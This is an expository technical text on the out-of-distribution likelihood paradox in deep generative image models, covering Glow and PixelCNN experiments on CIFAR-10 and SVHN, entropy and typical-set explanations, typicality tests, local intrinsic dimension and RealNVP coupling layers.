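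*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) uses likelihoods of this kind to compress images. A compression program built on the model can store an image $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. Bits per dimension is then the size of the compressed file per colour value, compared with 8 bits uncompressed.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) draws a random code $z$, and a network called the decoder turns it into a distribution over images, $p(x\mid z)$. The likelihood of an image is the average of $p(x\mid z)$ over all codes, which is too expensive to compute. VAEs therefore use a second network, $q(z\mid x)$, to guess which codes could have produced the image, and report a lower bound:

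$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

### House numbers against photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues ran the founding experiment in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Each model then scored test images from its own dataset and from an unfamiliar one with the same image size. The models were small enough for a single graphics card, but the original, larger Glow did only slightly better on CIFAR-10 test images, at 3.35 bits per dimension.

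| Glow trained on | BPD, training images | BPD, test images | BPD, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The CIFAR-10 gap of 1.075 BPD, multiplied by 3,072 values, is about 3,300 bits per image, which corresponds to a density roughly $10^{994}$ times higher for the house numbers. The FashionMNIST gap is about 880 bits. The whole histogram of log-likelihoods is shifted, so a few odd images do not explain these averages. Choi and Jang independently found the same result for CIFAR-10 and SVHN that year.

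Nalisnick and colleagues also found this effect with PixelCNN and VAEs, and with other datasets. A Glow trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers (SVHN) a higher likelihood than faces. One trained on ImageNet gave house numbers and, by a smaller margin, CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than ImageNet images. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh's PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10, gave CIFAR-10 test images 3.12 BPD and SVHN 2.13, where lower BPD means higher likelihood. The effect also occurs in newer kinds of model, and *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms it for rectified flows.

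The effect runs in one direction only. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, measured how well a flow's likelihood detects each dataset when the other supplies the training data:

| Flow trained on | OOD data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 |

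When the training data is CIFAR-10, house numbers get the higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs. A detector that flagged high likelihoods instead of low ones would catch house numbers very well, but it would accept random noise, which gets a very low likelihood. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives noise 15.8 BPD, nearly twice what it takes to store the noise uncompressed. This reversed detector would also do terribly on every pair of datasets in the table where the ordinary detector does well. The obvious next idea is to flag both extremes, as the typicality test does.

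Images of a single colour get the highest likelihoods of all. The CIFAR-10 Glow assigns a uniform grey image 0.589 BPD, about a sixth of what it assigns a CIFAR-10 test image. The FashionMNIST model assigns an all-black image 0.339 BPD. A model trained on simple data can fail in the same way when the test data are even simpler. In *Likelihood Regret* (2020), a VAE trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.982 but single-colour images with an AUROC of only 0.213.

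Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for a flaw in the models that might explain the result. House numbers scored higher throughout training, so overtraining was not the cause and stopping early would not have helped. They also trained five Glow models from different random starting points and averaged their likelihoods, but the gap barely changed, so the result was not due to one unlucky training run.

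The volume term seemed a more likely cause. House numbers got slightly lower values than CIFAR-10 images on the first term of the formula, as they should, but their higher values on the volume term more than made up the difference. Training also favors making the volume term large. So the researchers built a constant-volume Glow, in which the coupling layers only shift values and never rescale them. This makes the volume term the same for every image, but house numbers still got higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

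The volume term still matters in an ordinary Glow. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found that sorting CIFAR-10 test images by volume term gave almost the same order as sorting them by likelihood, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But when the volume term cannot vary, the density under the base distribution favours simpler images instead. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) simplified images step by step by averaging neighbouring pixels. Simpler images got a higher base density in all five flow designs they tried, including two with a fixed volume term.

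### Narrower data score higher

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the variance of the data. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution and $q$ the distribution of the unfamiliar images, and suppose both have the same mean $x_0$. Near $x_0$, the model's log-density is approximately

$$\log p(x) \approx \log p(x_0) + g^\top(x-x_0) + \tfrac12 (x-x_0)^\top H (x-x_0),$$

where $g$ holds its slopes at $x_0$ and $H$ its second derivatives, which measure curvature. Now average over each distribution. The constant is the same for both, and the slope term averages to zero because $x_0$ is the mean. The last term averages to $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Subtracting gives

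$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(H(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big).$$

If the log-density curves downwards in every direction, as it does around a peak, data that vary less than the training data get a higher average likelihood.

For a Gaussian model the formula is exact, because its log-density has no terms beyond the second order. Let the training data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and let the model be perfect. Then $H$ is minus the identity matrix. Unfamiliar data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 in each dimension get an average log-density that is higher by

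$$\tfrac12\times 3072\times(1-0.25) = 1152 \text{ nats},$$

or about 1,660 bits (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). Nothing went wrong in training here, since there was no training.

For the constant-volume Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the formula to a comparison of pixel variances. The variances, summed over the pixels of each colour channel, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Because SVHN has the lower variance in all three channels, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the network has learned, which fits the result with five models. They concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and less variance. Swapping the two datasets reverses the sign of the predicted difference, which fits the asymmetry. They also tested the explanation by pulling all pixel values towards mid-grey,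 which reduces the variance. As predicted, this raised the likelihood of both datasets.

They called the approximation crude, and it has several weak points. The two datasets' means differ by up to 38 grey levels out of 255 at some positions. The reduction to pixel variances treats the shifts in the coupling layers as constants, although networks compute them from the image. Osada and colleagues object that the approximation also assumes that the base density and the volume term have similar values across datasets, when the measured values differ considerably.

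Lu and colleagues tested the variance explanation by adding faint noise to the SVHN house numbers. The noise raised the images' pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. (They report 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but this change fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or less than two grey levels.) Under the variance explanation, the noise should have barely changed the likelihoods, but those of the noisy house numbers fell below CIFAR-10's.

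This refutes the comparison of pixel variances, but not necessarily the formula with full covariance matrices. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.999. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0064 raises each pixel's variance by less than 0.1%, but raises the variance of the difference between them by 66%. If the model's density falls off steeply in that direction, faint noise greatly lowers the likelihood. Lu and colleagues still have a good case that an expansion around a single average image is too coarse for real photographs.

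### Simple data need fewer bits

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, take the definition of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, put a test distribution $Q$ with density $q$ in place of the training distribution, and rearrange it into an identity that holds for any model $P_\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathbb{H}(Q), \qquad \mathbb{H}(Q) = -\mathbb{E}_Q[\log q(x)].$$

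A detector should measure the divergence, since it grows as $Q$ departs from the model. The entropy $\mathbb{H}(Q)$ depends only on the test data. In terms of compression, the entropy is the average file size under the best possible compressor for $Q$, and the divergence is the average increase in file size from using a compressor built for a different distribution. Simple data have low entropy, so they can get a high likelihood even from a model that fits them badly.

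In the Gaussian example, the narrow data diverge from the model by a large amount, 977 nats, but their entropy is 2,129 nats lower than that of the training data. Subtracting the first number from the second gives the same 1,152 nats as before.

The entropy of SVHN's house-number photographs is unknown, but the Glow experiments put an upper limit on it. A Glow trained on SVHN gave SVHN test images 2.057 bits per dimension (BPD), and no model can average less than the entropy. The CIFAR-10 Glow gave the same images 2.389 BPD, so its divergence from the SVHN distribution is at least 0.332 BPD, or about 1,020 bits per image. By the same reasoning, the FashionMNIST Glow's divergence from MNIST is at least 450 bits. Both models therefore fit the unfamiliar images much worse than a model trained on them would. The images still get high likelihoods because their entropy is so low.

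The identity also explains most of the other observations. A single fixed image has no entropy, which is why a plain grey picture can score so well. When the training data are simpler than the unfamiliar images, the entropy and the divergence both lower the likelihood of the unfamiliar images, so detection works.

The identity concerns averages, but a detector has to judge single images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to extend the result to single images. Let $\mu$ be the amount by which the average log-likelihood of the unfamiliar data exceeds that of the training distribution, and let $\sigma^2$ be the sum of the variances of the two log-likelihoods. If $\mu$ is positive, a random unfamiliar input has a higher likelihood than a random familiar one with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example, $\mu$ is 1,152 and $\sigma^2$ is 1,632, so a random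 input from the narrow data has the higher likelihood at least 99.8% of the time.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the role of entropy by raising it. They added noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01, the AUROC was close to 1. They argue that damage to the image content does not explain the improvement, because collapsing an image to a single colour also destroys its content but makes detection worse. The experiment does not isolate entropy completely, because the noise also changes the divergence.

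### What neither account explains

The entropy identity holds for every model, so it does not explain why the CIFAR-10 Glow's divergence from SVHN is not much larger. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would have infinite divergence from SVHN. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and conclude that poor fit may be part of the problem, while Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider poor fit the main cause.

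Kamkari and colleagues object that real flows also assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images they generated. A model fits its own output perfectly, so a poor fit to the training data can't explain this result. Kamkari and colleagues add that the flows never generate anything like the unfamiliar images, despite giving them such a high density.

The Glow figures show how easily a model can assign high likelihood to images it almost never generates. Suppose a model nearly always draws from a good model of CIFAR-10 but, with probability $w$, draws from the Glow trained on SVHN. It needs at most $\log_2(1/w)$ more bits than the SVHN Glow to encode a house number. With $w=2^{-1020}$, or about one in $10^{307}$, it would give SVHN at most the 2.389 BPD that Nalisnick and colleagues measured. Nobody would ever see it generate a house number, and its likelihood on the training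 data would fall by far too little to measure, so training does almost nothing to prevent such an error.

A model trained on house numbers would make the reverse error if it rated CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers. It would have to encode them in fewer than the 2.06 bits per dimension it needs for house numbers, when even a Glow model trained only on CIFAR-10 needs 3.46. Kamkari and colleagues similarly argue that because simple images vary in fewer directions, a model can give them a high density while assigning them almost no probability.

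This shows that the error carries little penalty, but not why models trained only on photographs of animals and vehicles make it. The simpler photographs in the training set do not seem to be the cause. Lu and colleagues retrained three kinds of model on only the tenth of CIFAR-10 that had received the lowest likelihood, which consists of busy, textured pictures. The new models ranked test images almost as before, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 1.00, and still gave simple images the highest likelihoods. Glow largely kept its ranking even after training on a single complex picture (0.84 to 0.89), though PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, did not (0.13). Lu and colleagues leave the cause open. One possible cause is that models mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and these relationships differ little between kinds of images.

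Likelihoods work better on data without this structure. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, used a flow to find anomalies in 47 datasets of ordinary tables. It had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods, at 0.86. Reversals were rare, although they count one only when most of the other methods clearly beat the flow, which excludes datasets on which every method does badly. They attribute the rarity to weaker correlations between columns and to lower dimension, since most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns.

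The Gaussian example shows why dimension matters. If the unfamiliar data have a variance of 0.8, about the ratio of SVHN's pixel variance to CIFAR-10's, then in 10 dimensions an unfamiliar sample gets a higher likelihood than a familiar one in 63% of pairs. In 3,072 dimensions, it does so in practically all of them.

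## Density, probability mass and typical sets

Generative models almost never produce the images they rate as most likely. The FashionMNIST Glow gave an all-black picture a higher density than any other input its testers tried, but nobody saw it generate one. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for high-density images in diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps. They changed the final steps to steer towards high density. On CIFAR-10, the result had a higher likelihood than all 512 ordinary samples at every noise level they tried. On larger images, the densest results were blurry photographs or flat cartoon drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and more blur raised it further.

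Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some consider it normal for any high-dimensional distribution, others attribute it to an error in the fitted model, and others to the shape of the high-density regions.

### Where the samples lie

Density is probability per unit of volume. A region's probability mass, the chance that a randomly drawn point falls in it, depends on both its density and its volume. In high-dimensional spaces, volume can matter more than density.

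Practically all samples from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, lie in a thin shell between 52 and 59 from the centre. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared normal variables. Each square averages 1, so the distance is about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55.4, and its standard deviation is only 0.7.

The density is highest at the centre, about $10^{667}$ times higher than on the shell. But a ball of half the shell's radius has about $10^{925}$ times less volume than a ball that reaches the shell, so despite the higher density, the Gaussian produces a point in the inner ball only about once in $10^{426}$ draws. The narrow data in the earlier example, with a variance of 0.25, lie at the edge of this inner ball. They have a much higher density than the Gaussian's own samples, even though the Gaussian almost never produces points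 there.

Information theory has a name for the region where the samples do lie. For a distribution $p$ with entropy $H$, the typical set consists of the sequences $x_1,\dots,x_N$ that satisfy

$$H-\epsilon \;\le\; -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) \;\le\; H+\epsilon .$$

These are the sequences whose average log-likelihood is close to what one would expect. If the draws are independent and $N$ is large enough, the typical set has a probability above $1-\epsilon$. For a single draw from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the condition reduces to

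$$\tfrac12\left|\,d-\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right|\le\epsilon,$$

which describes the shell.

The theorem concerns long sequences, and a single image is a sequence of length one. It still applies to the Gaussian because the log-density is a sum over thousands of independent dimensions, which can be treated as a long sequence. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, so they cannot be treated this way. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) knew of comparable guarantees only for special classes, such as log-concave distributions, and the distribution of photographs may not belong to any of these classes.

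### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that a detector should ask whether inputs lie in the model's typical set, instead of whether their density is high. Their test takes a batch of $M$ inputs and computes

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p_\theta(x_m)\;-\;\hat H\right|,$$

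where $\hat H$ is an estimate of the entropy. A batch is suspicious if its average likelihood is too low or too high. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of size $M$ from held-out ID images, compute $\hat\epsilon$ for each, and take the value that 99% of them stay below.

Estimating the entropy by averaging $-\log p_\theta$ over the training images gave markedly better detection than averaging over images that the model generated, which is the obvious choice. The two averages would agree for a perfect model, so the difference suggests that the models' typical sets did not quite match those of the data.

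For Glow models, the test flagged these shares of unfamiliar batches, with false alarms on 0 to 2% of ID batches:

| Glow trained on | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

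With batches of ten images, the test completely solves the best-known failures, but it fails on other pairs of datasets. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even when each batch held 150 images, which Nalisnick and colleagues attributed to overlap between the two datasets. They had no such explanation for a Glow trained on celebrity faces, which gave CIFAR images and faces nearly the same range of likelihoods. The CIFAR images had a smaller $\hat\epsilon$ than the test faces, so no threshold could separate them at any batch size.

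The test's results also depend on the model. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged 1% of batches from NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, whatever the batch size. With a VAE trained on the same data, it flagged 99% of NotMNIST batches of two. Like any detector that uses only the likelihood, the test can't detect data whose likelihoods match those of the training data.

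They also tried a more literal test based on the Gaussian shell, measuring how far the vector $z$ that the flow assigns to an image lies from the shell of radius $\sqrt d$. Even with 25 images per batch, this test flagged none of the MNIST batches and only 35% of the SVHN batches. A flow doesn't necessarily map real images to a Gaussian distribution, and the test also ignores the volume term.

### One input at a time

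Unfamiliar images are easier to detect in batches because averaging their log-likelihoods reduces noise. The average of 25 values has a fifth of the standard deviation of a single value. Suppose that log-likelihoods are roughly normal and that those of unfamiliar images are one standard deviation higher on average. A two-sided test with a 1% false alarm rate then detects about 6% of single unfamiliar images, 72% of batches of ten, and 99% of batches of 25.

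This assumes that all the images in a batch come from the same source. A detector attached to a classifier may instead receive one image of a house number among thousands of ordinary photographs.

Wang and colleagues measured what remains of the test with single images. Their two-sided test flags an image if its likelihood lies far from the median for ID images, in either direction. They used it with a deep model (PixelCNN++ or the similar PixelSNAIL) and with a single Gaussian fitted to the pixels. The figures are AUROCs:

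| ID data | OOD data | Deep model, one-sided | Deep model, two-sided | Gaussian, one-sided | Gaussian, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Faces (CelebA) | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Testing both sides turns very bad results into mediocre ones. It also costs something where the ordinary test works, as with CIFAR-10 against faces.

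The Gaussian columns are more surprising. A Gaussian captures only the average image and how pairs of pixel values vary together, yet it fails on the same datasets as the deep models, and more severely. Wang and colleagues conclude that the failures may come from high-dimensional probability in general and are not clear evidence of a defect in deep networks. The effect does occur without a deep network, but this doesn't show that the deep models are sound, because a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs.

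Later work casts doubt on applying the idea of a typical set to single photographs. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a model related to diffusion models on greyscale ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels and computed the density it assigned to each of the 50,000 test images. The highest density was about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the lowest. For 50,000 draws from a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions, the ratio would be below $10^{200}$. Densities were highest for pictures of a small object on a blank background and lowest for heavily textured pictures.

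Such a spread in likelihood is possible only if volume makes up for density. Textured pictures must vastly outnumber plain ones, by nearly the same factor as each is less likely. ID images therefore don't concentrate in a thin shell that a detector could test for. A band of likelihoods wide enough to accept them can also accept many other inputs, while a narrow band rejects real photographs. The distribution also has a heavy tail at high likelihoods, so a two-sided test will tend to raise false alarms on plain but genuine pictures.

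*SCOPED* (2025), a detector for diffusion models, still starts from this idea, defining a sequence of points as OOD if it lies outside the typical set.

Another way to test a single image is to treat its thousands of dimensions as the sample. A $z$ whose 3,072 entries all equal 1 lies exactly on the shell, at a distance of $\sqrt{3072}$, but it clearly doesn't look like 3,072 independent draws from a Gaussian. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) use a flow to map an image to $z$, then check whether the entries of $z$ have the expected Gaussian distribution and whether they are correlated with one another. The image's score depends on whichever check gives the more extreme result compared with held-out ID images. In their experiments, this method detected OOD images better than single-image typicality, which still had a bias related to image complexity.

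Wang and colleagues had earlier applied a similar test to the errors a model makes when it predicts each value from those before it. On ID images these errors should be uncorrelated, and correlations between them suggest structure that the model does not capture. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this test detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.83 using PixelCNN++ and 0.95 using the Gaussian. Both models therefore held enough information to detect SVHN's house numbers, although they assigned them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

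### The case against typical sets

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject the typical set as an explanation. If the high density that models assign to house numbers is correct, then the true CIFAR-10 distribution must also assign them high density, and house numbers could in principle be drawn from it, which they find implausible. It would also mean that no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly, and that a wrong model could outperform the right one at detection, as in their Glow experiment with celebrity faces.

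This objection is weaker than it looks, because a rare mistake in collecting the data would be enough to give house numbers the higher density. CIFAR-10 came from a much larger collection of internet images. Suppose the collection process would let in a mislabelled house number once in a billion images. By the mixture calculation used earlier for Glow, encoding a house number under the true distribution then takes at most 30 bits more than under an ideal model of house numbers. If house numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 images by more than 30 bits, they have the higher density on average under the true distribution too. The Glow models needed over 4,000 bits more for a CIFAR-10 image than for an SVHN image, each encoded by the model trained on its own dataset. The overlap created by such a rare mistake would hardly affect the best possible detector.

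Their other objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the typical sequences have about 75 heads. The most likely single sequence, 100 heads, lies outside the typical set, even though it is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times more likely than any particular sequence with 75 heads.

If we replace one sequence with 75 heads in the typical set with the sequence of 100 heads, the new set is the same size and slightly more probable. If we then call everything outside this small, highly probable set OOD, the sequence of 100 heads is in-distribution and the one we removed is OOD. The typical set differs from the new set in that its members are all nearly equally likely, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath see no reason why OOD detection should need that property.

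Most people would still be suspicious of 100 heads in a row, because they can imagine a two-headed coin, which would produce this sequence every time, but can't imagine a device that always produces the particular sequence we threw out. Their suspicion comes from a guess about the alternative, as in a likelihood ratio. A typicality test relies on a similar guess, that OOD data may collect where the density is high, as house numbers and plain grey images happen to do.

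### An error too small to notice

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's own explanation is estimation error. They argue that the true density of house numbers under the CIFAR-10 distribution is zero, and that the models misestimate it in a region so small that the error shows up nowhere else.

They illustrate this with a distribution that is uniform over 1,000,000 elements, so that each has a probability of $10^{-6}$. The OOD data occupy 10,000 other elements, whose true probability is zero. Suppose a model moves 1% of the probability from the first group to the second and spreads it evenly:

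$$\text{each ID element: } \frac{0.99}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.99\times10^{-6},\qquad \text{each OOD element: } \frac{0.01}{10{,}000}=1.00\times10^{-6}.$$

Every OOD element is now more likely than every ID element, so a detector that flags low likelihoods gets every comparison between them wrong. But 99 of every 100 samples from the model are still ID, and the log-likelihood of ID data falls by only 0.01, from −13.8155 to −13.8255. If the OOD data occupy 100 elements, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to produce the same reversal, and the log-likelihood falls by only 0.0001. The difference between the number of ID and OOD elements can be far larger for images, because there are many more ways to fill a picture with texture than with smooth colour.

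As with the earlier mixture of Glow models, ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also trained a PixelCNN++ with an added penalty that lowered the likelihood of OOD images, and its likelihoods on ID data stayed high. So the same kind of network can either make the error or avoid it, and ordinary training produces a model that makes it. Because the penalty required OOD images, the experiment is more useful as evidence about the error than as a way to build detectors.

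They reinterpret the success of the typicality test in the same way. If a model gives some OOD images too high a likelihood, flagging unusually high likelihoods will catch them, whatever the true density is. We therefore can't use the test's results to decide whether the typical set or estimation error is the right explanation.

### Thin regions and local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues argue that a region with high density but almost no probability mass must be thin in more directions than the region where the ID data lie.

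Their example is a model in three dimensions that mixes two Gaussians far apart. The ID part has standard deviations $(\sigma,\sigma,\varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon$ much smaller than $\sigma$, so it is a flat disc. The OOD part has standard deviations $(\varepsilon,\sigma,\varepsilon)$, so it is a needle, and it has a small weight $\delta$. The height of a Gaussian's peak is its weight divided by $(2\pi)^{3/2}$ times the product of its standard deviations. With $\sigma=1$, $\delta=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$,

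$$p(\mu_{\text{in}})\approx\frac{0.999}{15.75\times10^{-4}}\approx 634,\qquad p(\mu_{\text{out}})\approx\frac{0.001}{15.75\times10^{-8}}\approx 6350.$$

At its peak, the needle is ten times as dense as the disc, but it holds only 0.1% of the probability mass, so only about one in a thousand samples from the model will come from it.

The needle is thin in one of the two directions in which the disc is wide, and that alone multiplies its density by $\sigma/\varepsilon$, here 10,000. If it were thin in $k$ such directions, the ratio of its peak density to the disc's would be about $\delta(\sigma/\varepsilon)^k$. An OOD region that is only ten times thinner in each of 100 directions could therefore hold a fraction $\delta = 10^{-99}$ of the mass and still be about ten times denser. Simple images plausibly vary little in many of the directions in which complicated ones vary widely.

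The local intrinsic dimension (LID) at a point is the number of wide directions there, which is 2 on the disc and 1 on the needle. The LID also determines how fast the mass inside a small ball around the point grows as the ball expands, so density and LID together indicate how much mass lies nearby.

For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the LID from the matrix of derivatives of the map from $z$ to $x$. Its singular values measure how far the image moves when $z$ takes a small step in each of $d$ perpendicular directions. All of them are positive, but many are nearly zero, so the estimate is the number that exceed a cutoff. No single cutoff worked for every dataset, so they chose cutoffs that made their estimate match a simpler one, which counts the directions in which a training image's nearest neighbours vary.

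Their detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and its LID are both high. A low likelihood means low density, and a high likelihood with a low LID means a dense region with almost no mass. The table compares this with the likelihood alone, again by AUROC:

| Trained on | OOD data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion model, likelihood | Diffusion model, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
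| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. With two thresholds, many pairs give the same false positive rate, and the AUROC in the table uses whichever pair detects the most OOD images at each rate. Someone without OOD data can't know which pair that is. Setting the LID threshold to zero reduces the method to the ordinary likelihood detector, so by this measure it can never do worse than likelihood alone. The unchanged results in the last row therefore aren't evidence that the second threshold is harmless. The large gains in the first and third rows still show that density and LID together separate data that density alone ranks backwards.

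Guth and colleagues found the same link between density and dimension within ImageNet. High-density test images had low-dimensional neighbourhoods, and low-density images had neighbourhoods of nearly full dimension. This supports the geometric account, but a detector that looks for high density combined with low dimension may reject ordinary images that have both, such as a photograph of a small object on a white background. Guth and colleagues also found that the dimension depends on the size of the neighbourhood examined, so a single LID per image is a simplification. The method also needs the full matrix of derivatives, which Bomatter and colleagues note is practical to compute for Glow but requires too much computation for the larger flows now in use.

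### What would decide between the accounts

All three accounts accept that the fitted model gives house numbers a high density and almost no mass. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the typical set of the model, and their account of the model is compatible with the other two. The conflict began when later authors applied the typical-set account to the true distribution of the data. If the true density of house numbers is high, even a perfect model would fail and the remedy is a different test, but if that density is zero, the remedy is a better model.

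Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath on this question, since they find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They argue against poor fit on the grounds that the models also assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to their own samples. But in the example with a million elements, the model assigns higher likelihoods to OOD elements than to 99% of its own samples, and only because of a small error. The observation rules out an explanation that depends on the model fitting the training images badly overall, but it does not rule out an error confined to a thin region. Kamkari and colleagues' own account requires such an error if the true density in that region is zero.

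The true density of natural photographs is unknown, so researchers have built artificial cases in which they know it. Wang and colleagues trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated its distribution as the true one, and trained two other models on 80,000 images that it generated. They made outliers by setting half of the VAE's latent code $z$ to zero, which moves the code towards the dense centre of the latent distribution. The VAE gave these outliers higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, so their high density was real. Both trained models also gave the outliers higher likelihoods, but one of them, a capable energy-based model, separated the two groups much less than it should have.

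Guth and colleagues split ImageNet into halves and trained a model on images from each. With 100,000 training images per model, the two gave nearly the same density to every image they compared. The particular images in each training set therefore had little effect on those densities, though both models could share a bias. But the comparison covered only images from the two training sets. A more informative test would compare networks of different designs on images of house numbers. Disagreement would show that at least some of the models were wrong about those images, while if they agreed, any shared bias would have to be one common to very different networks.

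The training images can't establish whether the true distribution includes any house numbers. If house numbers made up one in a billion of the true distribution, a training set of 50,000 images would contain one with a probability of about 1 in 20,000. Such a training set would almost always look like one drawn from a distribution with no house numbers.

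## What generative models learn about images, and corrected scores

Normalizing flows trained on other photographs assign high densities to images of house numbers. To find out why, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined the coupling layers of trained flows in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They found that the layers had mostly learned to predict a pixel from its neighbours, which works on almost any photograph.

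### How a coupling layer guesses hidden pixels

Most of these experiments use RealNVP, a flow that preceded Glow. Its coupling layers use the visible part of the image, $x_b$, to shift the hidden part, $x_a$, and then rescale it:

$$y_a = \big(x_a + t(x_b)\big)\odot e^{s(x_b)}.$$

The entries of $s$ add to the log-likelihood, so training favours large ones. But a large $s$ also magnifies $x_a+t$, and the Gaussian base density penalises large outputs. A layer can make both terms high only if $x_a+t$ is close to zero, so $-t$ must be a good prediction of the hidden pixels $x_a$.

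Suppose a hidden pixel has the value 0.50 and $e^s$ is 50. Ignoring the later layers, this scaling adds $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats, to the log-likelihood. If the layer predicts 0.48, the error of 0.02 is scaled to 1 and subtracts 0.5 nats. If it predicts 0.20, the error of 0.30 is scaled to 15 and subtracts 112.5 nats. The network computes $s$ from the visible pixels alone, so a high likelihood requires both an accurate prediction and visible pixels that indicate the prediction is reliable.

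In the usual design, hidden and visible pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours on every side. Other layers split the image into coarser copies and hide some of them, which also leaves neighbours visible. A RealNVP trained only on FashionMNIST clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. The values of $s$ were largest in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour. This explains how simple images can get high likelihoods.

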